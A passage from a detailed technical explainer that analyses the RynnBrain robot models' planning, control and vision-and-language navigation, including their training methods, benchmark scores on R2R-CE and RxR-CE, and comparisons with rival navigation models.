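The difference from π0.5 is harder to interpret because the two controllers differ in both design and earlier training, and it isn't clear which mattered.

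### The planner and the controller together

Dang and colleagues also connected RynnBrain-Plan to RynnBrain-VLA on the Franka arm, so the robot could carry out the steps without a person. For comparison, they had Gemini write plans in words alone and π0.5 carry them out. They present this part of the evaluation as a test of how plans with coordinates improve a controller's performance, but they report only examples and give no success rates for either system.

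The examples show that the connection can work, but not how often. The success rate matters because even occasional failures add up over a long task. In the easy version of table bussing, the table holds two forks, two pens, a plate and a pen holder, so the robot has five things to pick up if the holder stays where it is. With a 77% chance of success for each, it would pick up all five without a failure only about 27% of the time (0.77⁵ ≈ 0.27). The hard version has nine things to pick up, which lowers the figure to about 10%. When a person carried out the steps, the larger RynnBrain-Plan completed every sub-task at both levels.

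This calculation is rough. It may be too pessimistic, since a robot can retry a missed grasp and the scenes in the grasping test may have been harder than a table with a few forks on it. But it also assumes that the planner makes no mistakes and that the arm never fails when putting something down, and a failed grasp can leave a misleading entry in the planner's history.

Success rates alone wouldn't have shown whether the coordinates help, either, because the two systems differ in their planner, their controller and the form of their instructions, and any of these could explain a difference in results. A better test would keep RynnBrain-Plan and RynnBrain-VLA and remove only the coordinates from the messages between them. For this, DAMO would need to train a version of the controller on instructions in words, since a model trained with coordinates would probably do badly without them.

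### The July 2026 controller

Li and colleagues' report on RynnBrain 1.1 describes a new RynnBrain-VLA. Its basic design is much the same, with action chunks, flow matching and a single network for images, words and actions, but its instructions are different. The example prompt in the report is to pour wine from a bottle into a glass and put the glass on the table, with no coordinates or marked first frame.

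It also covers a whole task, which RynnBrain-Plan would have split into several sentences. Li and colleagues count five sub-tasks in their wine-pouring test. In another test, the robot pours petals out of a container, and the controller has to judge from the camera images when the container is empty before it goes on, a decision that a planner could have made instead.

Li and colleagues don't mention a planner in their account of the robot tests. The software they describe has one layer that runs the VLA, one that handles timing and one that communicates with the particular robot. They list task planning among their intended additions to a future robot system. The tests therefore very likely involved no planner and measured a VLA working alone from a plain instruction. Their results are useful evidence about RynnBrain as a starting point for controllers, but they don't show whether RynnBrain-Plan's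 sentences help a robot.

DAMO used three robots. The Astribot S1 has two arms with grippers, the Tianji-Wuji has two arms with dexterous hands, and the Unitree G1 is a humanoid with three-fingered hands. Since these need different commands, Li and colleagues defined a shared list of 81 numbers, with a fixed place for each part of a robot's body. Each robot uses only the places that apply to it:

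| Part of the body | Places in the list | Astribot S1 | Tianji-Wuji | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm joints | 14 | 14 | 14 | – |
| Position of the end of each arm | 18 | – | – | – |
| Grippers | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Hands | 40 | – | 40 | 14 |
| Torso | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Head | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| **Total** | **81** | **23** | **54** | **14** |

During training, the loss ignores the places that a robot doesn't use, so one model can learn from recordings of several robots at once. Li and colleagues hope that a skill such as reaching for an object will carry over from one robot to another. This is most plausible for the Astribot and the Tianji-Wuji, since both use the 14 places for arm joints. The G1 shares much less, because most of its movement comes from 64 numbers outside the list, which go to SONIC, a separate controller that coordinates its whole body.

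Each chunk has 32 steps, but the model starts computing a new chunk after every five steps, while the robot is still carrying out the old one. To avoid a jerk when the robot switches chunks, the software uses a method called Real-Time Chunking. It estimates from the last ten computation times how many steps the robot will take before the new chunk is ready, and makes the start of the new chunk match those steps. After that, the new chunk has to match the old one less and less, and eventually not at all, so its later steps can respond to the newest images.

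Two control loops run alongside the model. One runs 30 times a second and, among other things, controls when the model starts a new chunk. The other sends commands to the robot 200 times a second, filling in the positions between the model's steps. Li and colleagues don't specify how long each step lasts. If it lasts one cycle of the slower loop, a chunk covers about a second of movement, and the model starts a new one about six times a second. The model and both loops ran on a workstation with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

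### The July tests

In the main comparison, the Astribot had to sprinkle petals and pour wine, and the Tianji-Wuji had to grab spatulas. DAMO ran 20 trials of each task, with the objects in random starting positions, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot completed every sub-task. It compared RynnBrain-VLA with π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and a VLA it had built the same way from Alibaba's general Qwen model.

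| Controller | Petals | Wine | Spatulas | Average success rate | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based VLA | 65% | 65% | 50% | 60.0% | 36 |
| π0.5 | 60% | 65% | 70% | 65.0% | 39 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 75% | 65% | 80% | 73.3% | 44 |
| RynnBrain-VLA, trained separately for each task | 85% | 80% | 95% | 86.7% | 52 |
| RynnBrain-VLA, trained on all tasks together | 85% | 95% | 95% | 91.7% | 55 |

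This test is much stronger evidence for the base model than the February one. The Qwen-based VLA and the separately trained RynnBrain-VLA had the same demonstrations, training settings and chunk length, so the main difference was what their base models had learned. RynnBrain-VLA succeeded 16 more times in 60 trials. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one in 500 such tests. RynnBrain-VLA also completed an average of 91% of the sub-tasks in each trial, compared with 68% for the Qwen-based VLA.

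More than half of that lead comes from the spatulas, where the score is 19 successes to 10. On the two Astribot tasks together it is 33 to 26, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage may be larger for dexterous hands than for grippers, but the evidence is weak because DAMO ran only one task with dexterous hands.

RynnBrain-VLA had eight more successes than GR00T N1.7, the best of the outside models. Two equally good controllers would differ by that much about 11% of the time. These averages cover two of the three robots and exclude the G1. In a separate chair-pulling test, the G1 succeeded in 90% of trials with RynnBrain-VLA and 75% with GR00T N1.7, or 18 successes against 15 if DAMO ran its usual 20 trials.

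Li and colleagues also argue that robots can learn from each other's data, because the version trained on all tasks and robots did better than the separately trained ones. But it had three more successes, all in pouring wine, and the other two success rates didn't change. Sprinkling petals is also a pouring task on the same robot, so its demonstrations might have helped with the wine even if the recordings from other robots contributed nothing. Training one version on the Astribot's tasks alone would show whether the other robots' recordings helped.

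The same method worked on three very different robots, which Alibaba DAMO Academy's model card for *RynnBrain1.1 2B* describes as "strong cross-platform generalization". However, DAMO collected demonstrations on each robot before testing, so the results don't show that RynnBrain-VLA could control a robot it had never been trained on.

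## How was RynnBrain trained to navigate, and what does RynnBrain-Nav tell a robot to do?

RynnBrain-Nav guides a robot through a building using written directions and pictures from one ordinary camera. It tells the robot to move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. DAMO trained it on about 750,000 clips of simulated routes, then let it travel by itself in the simulator and retrained it on the correct moves for the places it reached. Two rounds of this retraining raised its success rate from 50.6% to 58.5%, and a third added almost nothing. DAMO has published examples from real buildings, but no success rate for them.

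### Directions without a map

Researchers call this task vision-and-language navigation. The robot has to follow written directions, such as "go down the hall, turn left at the desk and stop by the kettle", through a building it hasn't seen in training.

In early versions of the task, a simulated robot jumped between fixed points, often metres apart, where a photographer had taken panoramic pictures. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) replaced the jumps with small movements through 3D scans of real buildings. This made the task much harder. An average route takes about 56 moves instead of four to six jumps, and the robot can get stuck on furniture. It has no map and doesn't know its own position or heading. The paper's best model reached the goal on about a third of routes in unfamiliar buildings.

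DAMO tests RynnBrain-Nav on this harder version, VLN-CE (the CE stands for "continuous environments"). RynnBrain-Nav gets only colour pictures from a single viewpoint, while some other models also use depth sensors, panoramic views or measurements of how far the robot has travelled. RynnBrain-Nav therefore needs little equipment, but it has to judge distances from how things look.

### From directions to moves

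DAMO's prompt gives the model the directions and asks for a sequence of actions chosen from `MOVE FORWARD`, `TURN LEFT`, `TURN RIGHT` and `STOP`. Unlike a step from RynnBrain-Plan, the answer contains no coordinates, so the base model's extensive training in marking places can help only indirectly, by improving how the model interprets camera images.

Images and moves alternate in one long dialogue. RynnBrain-Nav uses this history as RynnBrain-Plan does, but each turn has one image and one move instead of a full sentence.

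One of DAMO's real-building examples shows how this works. The directions are to go towards a black chair, turn left, pass a white board and stop at a red fire hydrant. Dang and colleagues don't give the distances, so suppose the chair is 3 metres ahead and the hydrant is 4.5 metres beyond the turn. With the step sizes in their report, 30 centimetres forward and 15 degrees per turn, a perfect run would look like this:

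| Part of the directions | Moves | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Go towards the black chair | `MOVE FORWARD` × 10 | 10 |
| Turn left by 90 degrees | `TURN LEFT` × 6 | 16 |
| Pass the white board and reach the hydrant | `MOVE FORWARD` × 15 | 31 |
| Stop | `STOP` | 32 |

The model has to work out from the latest picture that the robot has reached the chair, then switch from one kind of move to another, without outputting any signal that it has arrived. After four left turns, the chair may be out of view and the picture may show only a wall. The four turns in the history are then the best evidence that the robot needs two more to complete a right angle.

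The 30-centimetre step is longer than the forward move in the VLN-CE benchmark, which Krantz and colleagues define as 25 centimetres. Google's *RxR-Habitat Competition*, which is based on one of the two sets of directions in DAMO's tests, also specifies 25 centimetres, although its turns are 30 degrees. With the shorter step, the example would take 37 moves instead of 32.

The 30-centimetre figure is most likely a mistake in the report, since Dang and colleagues present their results as VLN-CE scores and don't mention changing the step. If DAMO did use 30 centimetres, its scores wouldn't be strictly comparable with those of other models. The difference also matters on a real robot, because `MOVE FORWARD` contains no distance and the robot's own software has to supply one. After ten moves, a robot with the wrong setting would be half a metre from where the step used in training would have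 put it. New pictures let the model correct some of this error, but probably not all of it.

### How much of the route the model remembers

DAMO took the alternating format from *StreamVLN* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a similar navigation model built on a different VLM. Wei, Wan and colleagues were mainly concerned about the length of the dialogue, because every image adds many tokens and a route can have dozens of images.

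A model can avoid reprocessing the whole dialogue at each turn by storing its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache. Wei and colleagues report that reusing the cache removes more than 99% of the time spent on reprocessing. But the cache keeps growing, and 2,000 tokens can take up about 5 gigabytes of memory.

StreamVLN keeps a window of up to eight recent turns in full. When the window fills, it discards the old prompts and moves, keeps a sample of eight images from the earlier part of the route as long-term memory, and starts a new window. The model has a detailed record of its recent moves and a rough record of earlier ones, however long the route is.

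Keeping more old images in memory helped StreamVLN only up to a point. After the first stage of training, its success rate was 37.3% with two old images, 45.5% with eight and 40.0% with all of them. Wei and colleagues suggest that a very long and varied input makes it harder for the model to generalize.

StreamVLN can also remove repeated views of the same spot. It uses depth measurements to place each image patch in a 3D grid and keeps only the newest patch in each cell. On one benchmark, this removed 28% of the memory tokens, and the success rate rose slightly, from 56.4% to 57.4%.

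It's less clear how RynnBrain-Nav handles its history. Dang and colleagues write that they organize their training data in StreamVLN's way, but they don't describe a window, a sampled memory or any removal of repeated views. Judging by the size of its dataset, RynnBrain-Nav very probably trained on eight-turn clips, as StreamVLN did, and may have reused StreamVLN's clips. Wei and colleagues found that a window of eight turns cuts their main training routes into about 450,000 clips, while four turns gives 815,000 and two gives 1.5 million. Dang and colleagues also report 450,000 clips, from the same datasets and the same number of buildings.

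RynnBrain-Nav could hold more than that. DAMO set the maximum training input to 16,384 tokens, which fits about 83 images, or all of an average route, if each image takes 196 tokens as in StreamVLN's memory. DAMO also reports sampling video at two frames per second, but this may not apply to navigation, because a simulated route has one image per turn and the wording closely matches the settings for RynnBrain-CoP. StreamVLN's method for removing repeated views is the part least likely to have carried over, because it needs depth measurements and RynnBrain-Nav uses none.

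If DAMO trained the model on short clips, giving it every image since the start of the route might produce worse directions, as happened when StreamVLN used its full memory. Following DAMO's notebook of example navigation code is safer than guessing.

### The training data

The 450,000 clips come from three datasets, all set in 60 scanned buildings from a collection called Matterport3D:

- R2R, or Room-to-Room, has directions written by people for routes of about 10 metres.
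- R2R-EnvDrop adds more routes in the same style, with directions written by a model.
- RxR, or Room-across-Room, has longer routes, of about 15 metres, and 126,000 directions in English, Hindi and Telugu.

DAMO added 300,000 samples from ScaleVLN, a much larger collection, to give the model more varied training data. Wei and colleagues also used 300,000 ScaleVLN samples, which covered 700 additional buildings.

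The total of 750,000 overstates the variety, because one long route produces several clips. Unlike the expert demonstrations for RynnBrain-Plan, new examples take little work to make once someone has scanned the building and written the directions, because software can compute the correct moves for any route in the simulator.

3D scans also have faults. When Krantz and colleagues moved the R2R routes into the scans, only 77% of the routes still worked. Some of the others crossed holes in the scan, and some were blocked by chairs that had moved between photographs.

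DAMO doesn't report how much each dataset contributed, but Wei and colleagues tested this for StreamVLN with nearly the same mixture. Their full version succeeded on 56.4% of R2R routes, compared with 52.8% without ScaleVLN and 47.9% without RxR. RxR's longer routes and more detailed directions therefore seem to help even on the shorter R2R routes.

StreamVLN's training also included 478,000 general samples, such as questions about videos, to preserve the model's other abilities. Dang and colleagues list no such data for RynnBrain-Nav and don't report how well it still answers questions or marks objects. The base model is probably the better choice for those tasks.

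### The settings and the starting model

DAMO updated all of the model's weights in one pass through the 750,000 samples, making about 2,900 updates with batches of 256. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the language model and the projector, ten times the rate DAMO had used to train the 8B base model. The vision encoder kept its earlier rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. So navigation training changed how the model chooses words much faster than how it processes images, which makes sense because the task uses familiar kinds of images but requires a new kind of answer.

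DAMO trained RynnBrain-Nav-8B from RynnBrain-8B, according to both the official model card by Dang and colleagues and the technical report. The hosting company Featherless, in *RynnBrain-Nav-8B* (2026), instead describes the model as built on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Featherless seems to have left out the intermediate model, since RynnBrain-8B itself came from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. DAMO also trained navigation models directly from Qwen3-VL for comparison, but it doesn't list them among its published models.

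Featherless also says RynnBrain-Nav's plans include the locations of objects and the points to act on, but that describes the RynnBrain family, and RynnBrain-Plan in particular.

### Learning from its own mistakes

A model trained only on correct routes has no examples of what the building looks like away from those routes. If it picked the wrong move 2% of the time, only about a third of its 55-move routes would be free of mistakes (0.98⁵⁵ ≈ 0.33). Many mistakes do no harm, but some leave the robot facing a wall or in a room that no training route enters. The robot is more likely to make further mistakes there because nothing in the training data looks similar.

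DAMO addressed this with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which has four steps:

1. The model learns from correct routes.
2. It travels through the simulator using its own moves, and sometimes drifts off the route.
3. An expert gives the correct move for the places it reached. For StreamVLN, the expert was a program that finds the shortest path in the simulator.
4. The researchers add these new examples to the old data and train the model again.

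In the fire hydrant example, the model might turn left five times instead of six. It would then walk at a slight angle towards the right-hand wall of the corridor. The original data might have no pictures of a wall seen from this angle. With DAgger, the expert labels the pictures from this walk `TURN LEFT`, so the retrained model has an example of how to recover.

DAMO ran three rounds, on routes from R2R, RxR and EnvDrop. The success rate, the share of routes where the model stops close enough to the goal, rose from 50.6% to 56.4% after one round and to 58.5% after two. Dang and colleagues call the third round's improvement "marginal" and don't give a figure. They also don't name the benchmark, but it is presumably R2R, where the finished model scores 58.6%. If that model includes the third round, the improvement would have been 0.1 percentage points.

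StreamVLN gained about as much from DAgger. It succeeded on 56.4% of R2R routes when trained with 240,000 DAgger samples, compared with 50.2% when trained on the same mixture without them. Two different base models each gained about six points, so a first round of DAgger seems to help reliably. However, neither team compared DAgger with an equal number of extra samples from correct routes, so some of the gain may come simply from having more training data.

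Dang and colleagues attribute the weak third round to the model's behaviour becoming more stable, since a model that drifts less produces fewer new situations to learn from. Another likely reason is that every round used routes from the same datasets, so the model practised recovering in buildings it had already trained in, while the tests use new ones.

If the expert works like StreamVLN's, it computes the shortest path to the goal without taking the directions into account. After a wrong turn, that path might miss the white board, and the "correct" move would contradict the directions. DAgger is therefore better suited to teaching a model to get back on course than to teaching it what the directions mean.

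This training would also be hard to continue in a real building. The expert needs an accurate map and the robot's exact position, which a simulator always has. With a real robot, a person might have to supply each correction.

### Taking a step in a real building

In a basic simulator, the robot moves exactly as far as commanded. A real robot's wheels slip, and its feet land in slightly different places each time. According to AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), its 2019 navigation contest used exact movement, and the organizers added movement and sensing errors the next year to make it more realistic.

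For a forward move, the robot's own software therefore has to drive the wheels or legs, keep a legged robot balanced, measure how far the robot has gone and stop it at the right distance. Krantz and colleagues chose the four moves partly because standard motion controllers can carry them out. The software should also be able to block a move, since the model might output `MOVE FORWARD` when someone has just stepped in front of the robot. The history would then contain a forward move that never happened, much as RynnBrain-Plan's history can contain a failed grasp.

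Wei and colleagues used StreamVLN to control a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, with a camera that sent pictures to a computer with one Nvidia RTX 4090. The model took an average of 0.27 seconds to produce four moves, and communication added about 0.2 seconds indoors and a second outdoors. Producing four moves at once saves time, but the robot may travel up to a metre before the model responds to a new picture. RynnBrain-Nav might also produce several moves at once, because it is prompted for a sequence of actions, although the formula in DAMO's report pairs each image with a single move.

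StreamVLN's developers also found that their benchmark model wasn't ideal for real robots. In their release notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, they recommend a separate version that avoids obstacles better and no longer begins by turning on the spot when the directions don't mention a turn. The original model had learned this habit from its training routes. RynnBrain-Nav learned from the same datasets and may well have the same habit, but Dang and colleagues mention neither a correction nor a separate version for robots.

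Dang and colleagues' evidence from real buildings is two illustrated examples and some videos. One example is the route to the fire hydrant. In the other, the robot leaves a room, turns right, passes a white desk, turns right again and stops in front of some vending machines. Dang and colleagues write that the results show the model's "strong navigation ability", but they don't name the robot, describe the software that moved it, or report how many attempts they made and how many failed. The navigation videos on the project page lack these details too.

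The examples show that a model trained on scans can follow directions in a real corridor at least sometimes. Wei and colleagues tested StreamVLN more thoroughly, with 20 trials each in a hallway, a bedroom and an office where the robot had to go from room to room. They ran three other navigation models in the same places for comparison. DAMO has published no comparable test of RynnBrain-Nav, so that model's measured success rates all come from the simulator.

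## How well does RynnBrain-Nav follow directions, and what does its base model contribute?

In simulated buildings that were new to it, RynnBrain-Nav stopped at the goal on 58.6% of the routes in one test and 56.1% in another. Both scores are slightly higher than those of StreamVLN, the model whose data format DAMO adopted. Its main weakness is that it often reaches the goal but walks on. In the first test, it came close enough to the goal on 71.6% of routes. At the 2B size, starting from RynnBrain instead of Qwen3-VL raised the success rate by 7.2 points. But by June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team had built a much better navigation model directly on Qwen3-VL.

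### Two tests and five measures

The two tests, R2R-CE and RxR-CE, use routes and directions from R2R and RxR in VLN-CE's 3D scans. DAMO tested on the "val-unseen" routes, which are in buildings that aren't in the training data. *GlanceNav* (2026), a paper on another navigation model, lists 1,839 episodes, or attempts to follow one set of directions, in R2R-CE and 3,669 in the English part of RxR-CE. RxR-CE is harder because its longer routes give a robot more chances to go wrong.

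Researchers usually report five measures, which *Navi-Agent* (2026) and other papers define in much the same way:

- **Success rate** is the share of episodes in which the robot stops within 3 metres of the goal.
- **Oracle success rate** is the share in which it comes within 3 metres at any point, even if it doesn't stop there.
- **Navigation error** is the robot's average distance from the goal at the end.
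- **Path efficiency**, or SPL (success weighted by path length), lowers the credit for a success if the robot took a detour.
- **Path fidelity**, or nDTW (normalized dynamic time warping), measures how closely the robot kept to the route that the directions describe.

The simulator measures distance to the goal along the floor, going around walls, so a robot only a metre from the goal in a straight line may count as far away if a wall is between them.

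The formula for path efficiency is

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the distance the robot travelled. Suppose a robot attempts four routes with a shortest path of 10 metres each:

| Distance travelled | Did it stop at the goal? | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Yes | 1.0 |
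| 12.5 m | Yes | 0.8 |
| 20 m | Yes | 0.5 |
| 10 m | No | 0 |

The success rate is 75%, but the path efficiency is 57.5% (2.3 ÷ 4). Dividing path efficiency by success rate gives the average credit per successful route, which is about 77% here.

Path fidelity measures how closely the robot's whole path follows the reference route. It matches points on the two paths in order and converts the distances between them into a score from 0 to 100. With the usual 3-metre scale, a robot that walked the whole route 1.5 metres to one side would score about 61 (e^(−1.5/3) ≈ 0.61). This measure matters because a robot can reach the right place by the wrong route. If the directions say to pass a white board, a robot that takes a shortcut through another room could get the maximum score for success and path efficiency but a low score for path fidelity.

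### The lead over StreamVLN

Dang and colleagues report these scores for the 8B version, with StreamVLN's for comparison:

| Measure | RynnBrain-Nav, R2R-CE | StreamVLN, R2R-CE | RynnBrain-Nav, RxR-CE | StreamVLN, RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.6% | 56.9% | 56.1% | 52.9% |
| Oracle success rate | 71.6% | 64.2% | – | – |
| Path efficiency | 49.6% | 51.9% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Navigation error | 4.92 m | 4.98 m | 6.20 m | 6.22 m |
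| Path fidelity | – | – | 59.6 | 61.9 |

RynnBrain-Nav leads by 1.7 points on R2R-CE and 3.2 on RxR-CE. With R2R-CE's 1,839 episodes, a success rate of 58.6% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way (1.96 × √(0.586 × 0.414 ÷ 1,839) ≈ 0.023). The margin on RxR-CE is about 1.6 points. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time on R2R-CE and less than 1% of the time on RxR-CE.

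These estimates are too optimistic because they treat every episode as independent. The R2R-CE episodes come from only 11 buildings, so a model that navigates one confusing building poorly can fail many episodes. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports 40.8% success on RxR-CE for its own model, with an interval from 36.9% to 44.6%, more than twice as wide as the simple formula gives. The problem is smaller when two models attempt the same routes, because a difficult building lowers both scores. But a proper comparison would need the result for each route, and Dang and colleagues give only averages.

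StreamVLN's developers have also published more than one set of scores. *GlanceNav* lists success rates for StreamVLN of 56.4% on R2R-CE and 54.4% on RxR-CE, which would make RynnBrain-Nav's leads 2.2 and 1.7 points. Chance could then easily explain the lead on RxR-CE as well.

An outside test produced similar results. In *DeepInsight II*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the published versions of three models at XPENG Robotics, part of the Chinese carmaker XPENG. The third model was JanusVLN, another single-camera navigation model. All three had the same routes, one camera and a limit of 500 moves.

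| Model | Success on R2R-CE | Oracle success | Path efficiency | Navigation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 55.85% | 63.13% | 49.97% | 5.08 m |
| RynnBrain-Nav | 57.31% | 69.55% | 48.01% | 5.02 m |
| JanusVLN | 57.26% | 62.91% | 52.99% | 4.92 m |

In the *DeepInsight II* test, RynnBrain-Nav's success rate was 1.3 points lower than in DAMO's own test and 1.5 points higher than StreamVLN's. It succeeded on only one more route than JanusVLN, which took more direct paths. On RxR-CE, all three models' percentage scores were within 1.27 points of the published ones. The published scores therefore seem sound, although the test may not be fully independent, because the name Jiangpin Liu appears among both the paper's authors and RynnBrain's core contributors.

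No model can score 100% on RxR-CE. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* found 99 episodes (2.7%) whose goal the robot couldn't reach in the paper's version of the simulator. This lowers every model's score a little but has almost no effect on comparisons between them.

### Reaching the goal without stopping

RynnBrain-Nav's oracle success rate on R2R-CE is 13 points higher than its success rate, so on about 239 of the 1,839 routes the robot came within 3 metres of the goal but finished outside that range. In the fire hydrant example, the robot might follow every direction correctly but walk past the hydrant and stop 4 metres beyond it, which would count towards oracle success but not success.

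Dang and colleagues conclude that RynnBrain-Nav navigates well but doesn't stop precisely enough, and comparisons with other models support this. When StreamVLN gets within range of the goal, it stops there about 89% of the time (56.9 ÷ 64.2), compared with 82% for RynnBrain-Nav. DualVLN, another single-camera model from 2025, reaches the goal on 70.7% of routes and succeeds on 64.3%, or 91% of the routes where it reaches the goal. If RynnBrain-Nav stopped as reliably as DualVLN, its success rate would be about 65%.

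Alibaba's *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a general robot model with the same problem. Its oracle success rate is 69.0%, but its success rate is 57.5%. One likely cause is that `STOP` is rare in the training data, since it is the right answer only once in a route of dozens of moves. Judging distance from a single forward-facing camera is also difficult, and once the robot has passed the hydrant, the newest picture no longer shows it.

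However, some of RynnBrain-Nav's high oracle success may come from wandering, since a robot that explores more is more likely to pass near the goal by accident. On successful R2R-CE routes, RynnBrain-Nav's path efficiency averages 85%, compared with 91% for StreamVLN. This means RynnBrain-Nav walks roughly 18% further than necessary, and StreamVLN roughly 10%. The 7.4-point lead in oracle success therefore probably overstates how much better RynnBrain-Nav is at following directions. On RxR-CE, the two models' successful routes are about equally efficient, at 88% and 87%.

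### The claims and the scores

Dang and colleagues make several claims about RynnBrain-Nav's rank that don't match the scores in their own table:

| Claim | Scores in the table |
|---|---|
| Highest success rate on both tests | Correct |
| Highest oracle success rate on R2R-CE | Correct, with the next best at 65.0% |
| Second-best path efficiency on R2R-CE | Third, behind StreamVLN (51.9%) and ScaleVLN (51.0%) |
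| Lowest navigation error on R2R-CE, 4.92 m | Third, behind ETPNav (4.71 m) and ScaleVLN (4.80 m) |
| Lowest navigation error on RxR-CE, 4.92 m | 6.20 m, behind ETPNav (5.64 m) |

ETPNav and the ScaleVLN model, which comes from the same project as the ScaleVLN training data, use panoramic cameras, depth sensors and measurements of the robot's movement. Among the models in the table that use only one colour camera, RynnBrain-Nav has the lowest navigation error on both tests, so the claim would have been correct if limited to these models. The 4.92 metres given for RxR-CE looks like a copying mistake, since it is the R2R-CE result.

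The discussion also leaves out path fidelity on RxR-CE, where RynnBrain-Nav scores 59.6, while StreamVLN and ETPNav both score 61.9. RynnBrain-Nav reaches the goal more often than StreamVLN but follows the described route less closely. This may not matter for a delivery robot, but it does if the directions are meant to keep the robot out of certain rooms.

RynnBrain-Nav's path efficiency is 49.6% on both tests. This is unlikely to be another copying mistake, because the path efficiency in the XPENG test on RxR-CE was within 1.27 points of the published score.

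Dang and colleagues call these results state of the art, but their table omits some strong competitors. DualVLN had already scored 64.3% on R2R-CE and 61.4% on RxR-CE with one camera, and JanusVLN's developers had reported 60.5% on R2R-CE. *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026), from the same month as the RynnBrain report, describes a one-camera model whose success rates, 57.6% and 56.1%, are nearly the same as RynnBrain-Nav's and whose navigation errors, 4.74 and 5.79 metres, are lower. RynnBrain-Nav was therefore competitive when it came out, but it wasn't the best one-camera model.

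### Starting from RynnBrain or Qwen3-VL

Comparing RynnBrain-Nav with StreamVLN can't isolate what RynnBrain contributes, because the two differ in more than their base model. DAMO therefore fine-tuned RynnBrain and Qwen3-VL on the same navigation datasets and tested both on R2R-CE. For this comparison, it left out the repeated rounds of DAgger, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

At the 2B size, the version built on RynnBrain had a success rate 7.2 points higher than the one built on Qwen3-VL, and its path efficiency was 7.6 points higher. The success-rate gap is too large to put down to chance in the choice of routes, and it is much larger than the 1.4-point spread that *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* reports for three trained versions of its model. This is better evidence that the base model helps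 than the RynnBrain-Plan tests, which had no such control.

Dang and colleagues write that RynnBrain was also the better starting point at the larger sizes. But in their discussion they give a figure only for 2B and present it as especially notable, so the advantage is probably smaller at 8B, the size they released.

Since the base model had no navigation training, the benefit probably comes from a better understanding of space and first-person video. RynnBrain learned from about 2.5 million samples on spatial relations, many of them about indoor scenes. The 2B base model scores 70.5 on VSI-Bench, the test about room layouts, almost as high as the 8B's 71.0. But DAMO didn't train versions with parts of this training data removed, so the comparison doesn't show which parts helped.

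It also doesn't show how much of the advantage remains after DAgger. At 8B, DAgger raised RynnBrain-Nav's success rate by about eight points, and a model built on Qwen3-VL might gain more because it has more mistakes to correct. Testing both models after the same rounds of DAgger would show how much of the gap is left.

When trained without DAgger, StreamVLN did about as well as RynnBrain-Nav, although Wei and colleagues had started from an older VLM that wasn't made for robots. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two models' training data differed somewhat and StreamVLN may have handled its memory better, but it suggests that a navigation model can reach this level without RynnBrain.

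### The larger model

Both families improved from 2B to 8B, but the 30B-A3B mixture-of-experts model did not beat the 8B models early in training. Dang and colleagues suggest that navigation may not benefit from this design, or that the model needs a different training method.

A simpler explanation is that the 30B-A3B model has fewer than half as many active parameters as the 8B model. The larger RynnBrain-Plan still did better than the 8B version on average, mainly on a new task. Broad knowledge, which the extra parameters can store, may matter more for planning how to clear a table than for choosing between four moves. This is only a guess, because DAMO tested the planners and navigators in completely different ways.

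### Newer results on the same routes

In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*. With one camera, its 8B model succeeds on 65.7% of R2R-CE routes and 73.4% of RxR-CE routes, which is 7.1 and 17.3 points more than RynnBrain-Nav. The 4B version succeeds on 66.9% and 71.3%.

Like DAMO, the Qwen team started from Qwen3-VL, but it used 15.6 million training samples, about 20 times as many as DAMO used for RynnBrain-Nav before DAgger. The counts aren't directly comparable, because one of DAMO's clips contains several moves, but the difference in scale is still large. About 5.6 million of the Qwen team's samples came from R2R and RxR routes. The team made many variants of each route by rewording the directions three ways and using an image model to make the simulator's pictures look like photographs. The other samples covered tasks such as searching for objects,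 following people, driving cars and answering questions about images.

Qwen-RobotNav's output is also different. It predicts eight points along the path ahead, each with a position and a heading, instead of a word such as `TURN LEFT`. Its lead could come from this, from the larger dataset or from how it handles past images. Data is probably an important factor, because the Qwen team found that using more of its navigation data especially improved results on RxR-CE. Qwen-RobotNav navigates much better without RynnBrain as its base, but we don't know whether RynnBrain would have improved it further. The best way to find out would be to train RynnBrain with the Qwen team's method.

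Qwen-RobotNav's 8B model has a higher success rate with cameras facing all four directions than with a single camera: 72.1% versus 65.7% on R2R-CE, and 76.5% versus 73.4% on RxR-CE.

Other teams have since done better with one camera. *Robostral Navigate* (July 2026) reports 77.4% on R2R-CE and 75.1% on RxR-CE. Reinforcement learning added about four points on each test. The *X-Nav Technical Report* (November 2026) describes MELIOR-N, a navigation model that scores 70.5% on R2R-CE but only 60.9% on RxR-CE.

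| Model, with one camera | Published | R2R-CE success | RxR-CE success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualVLN | 2025 | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | February 2026 | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | June 2026 | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| Robostral Navigate | July 2026 | 77.4% | 75.1% |
| MELIOR-N | November 2026 | 70.5% | 60.9% |

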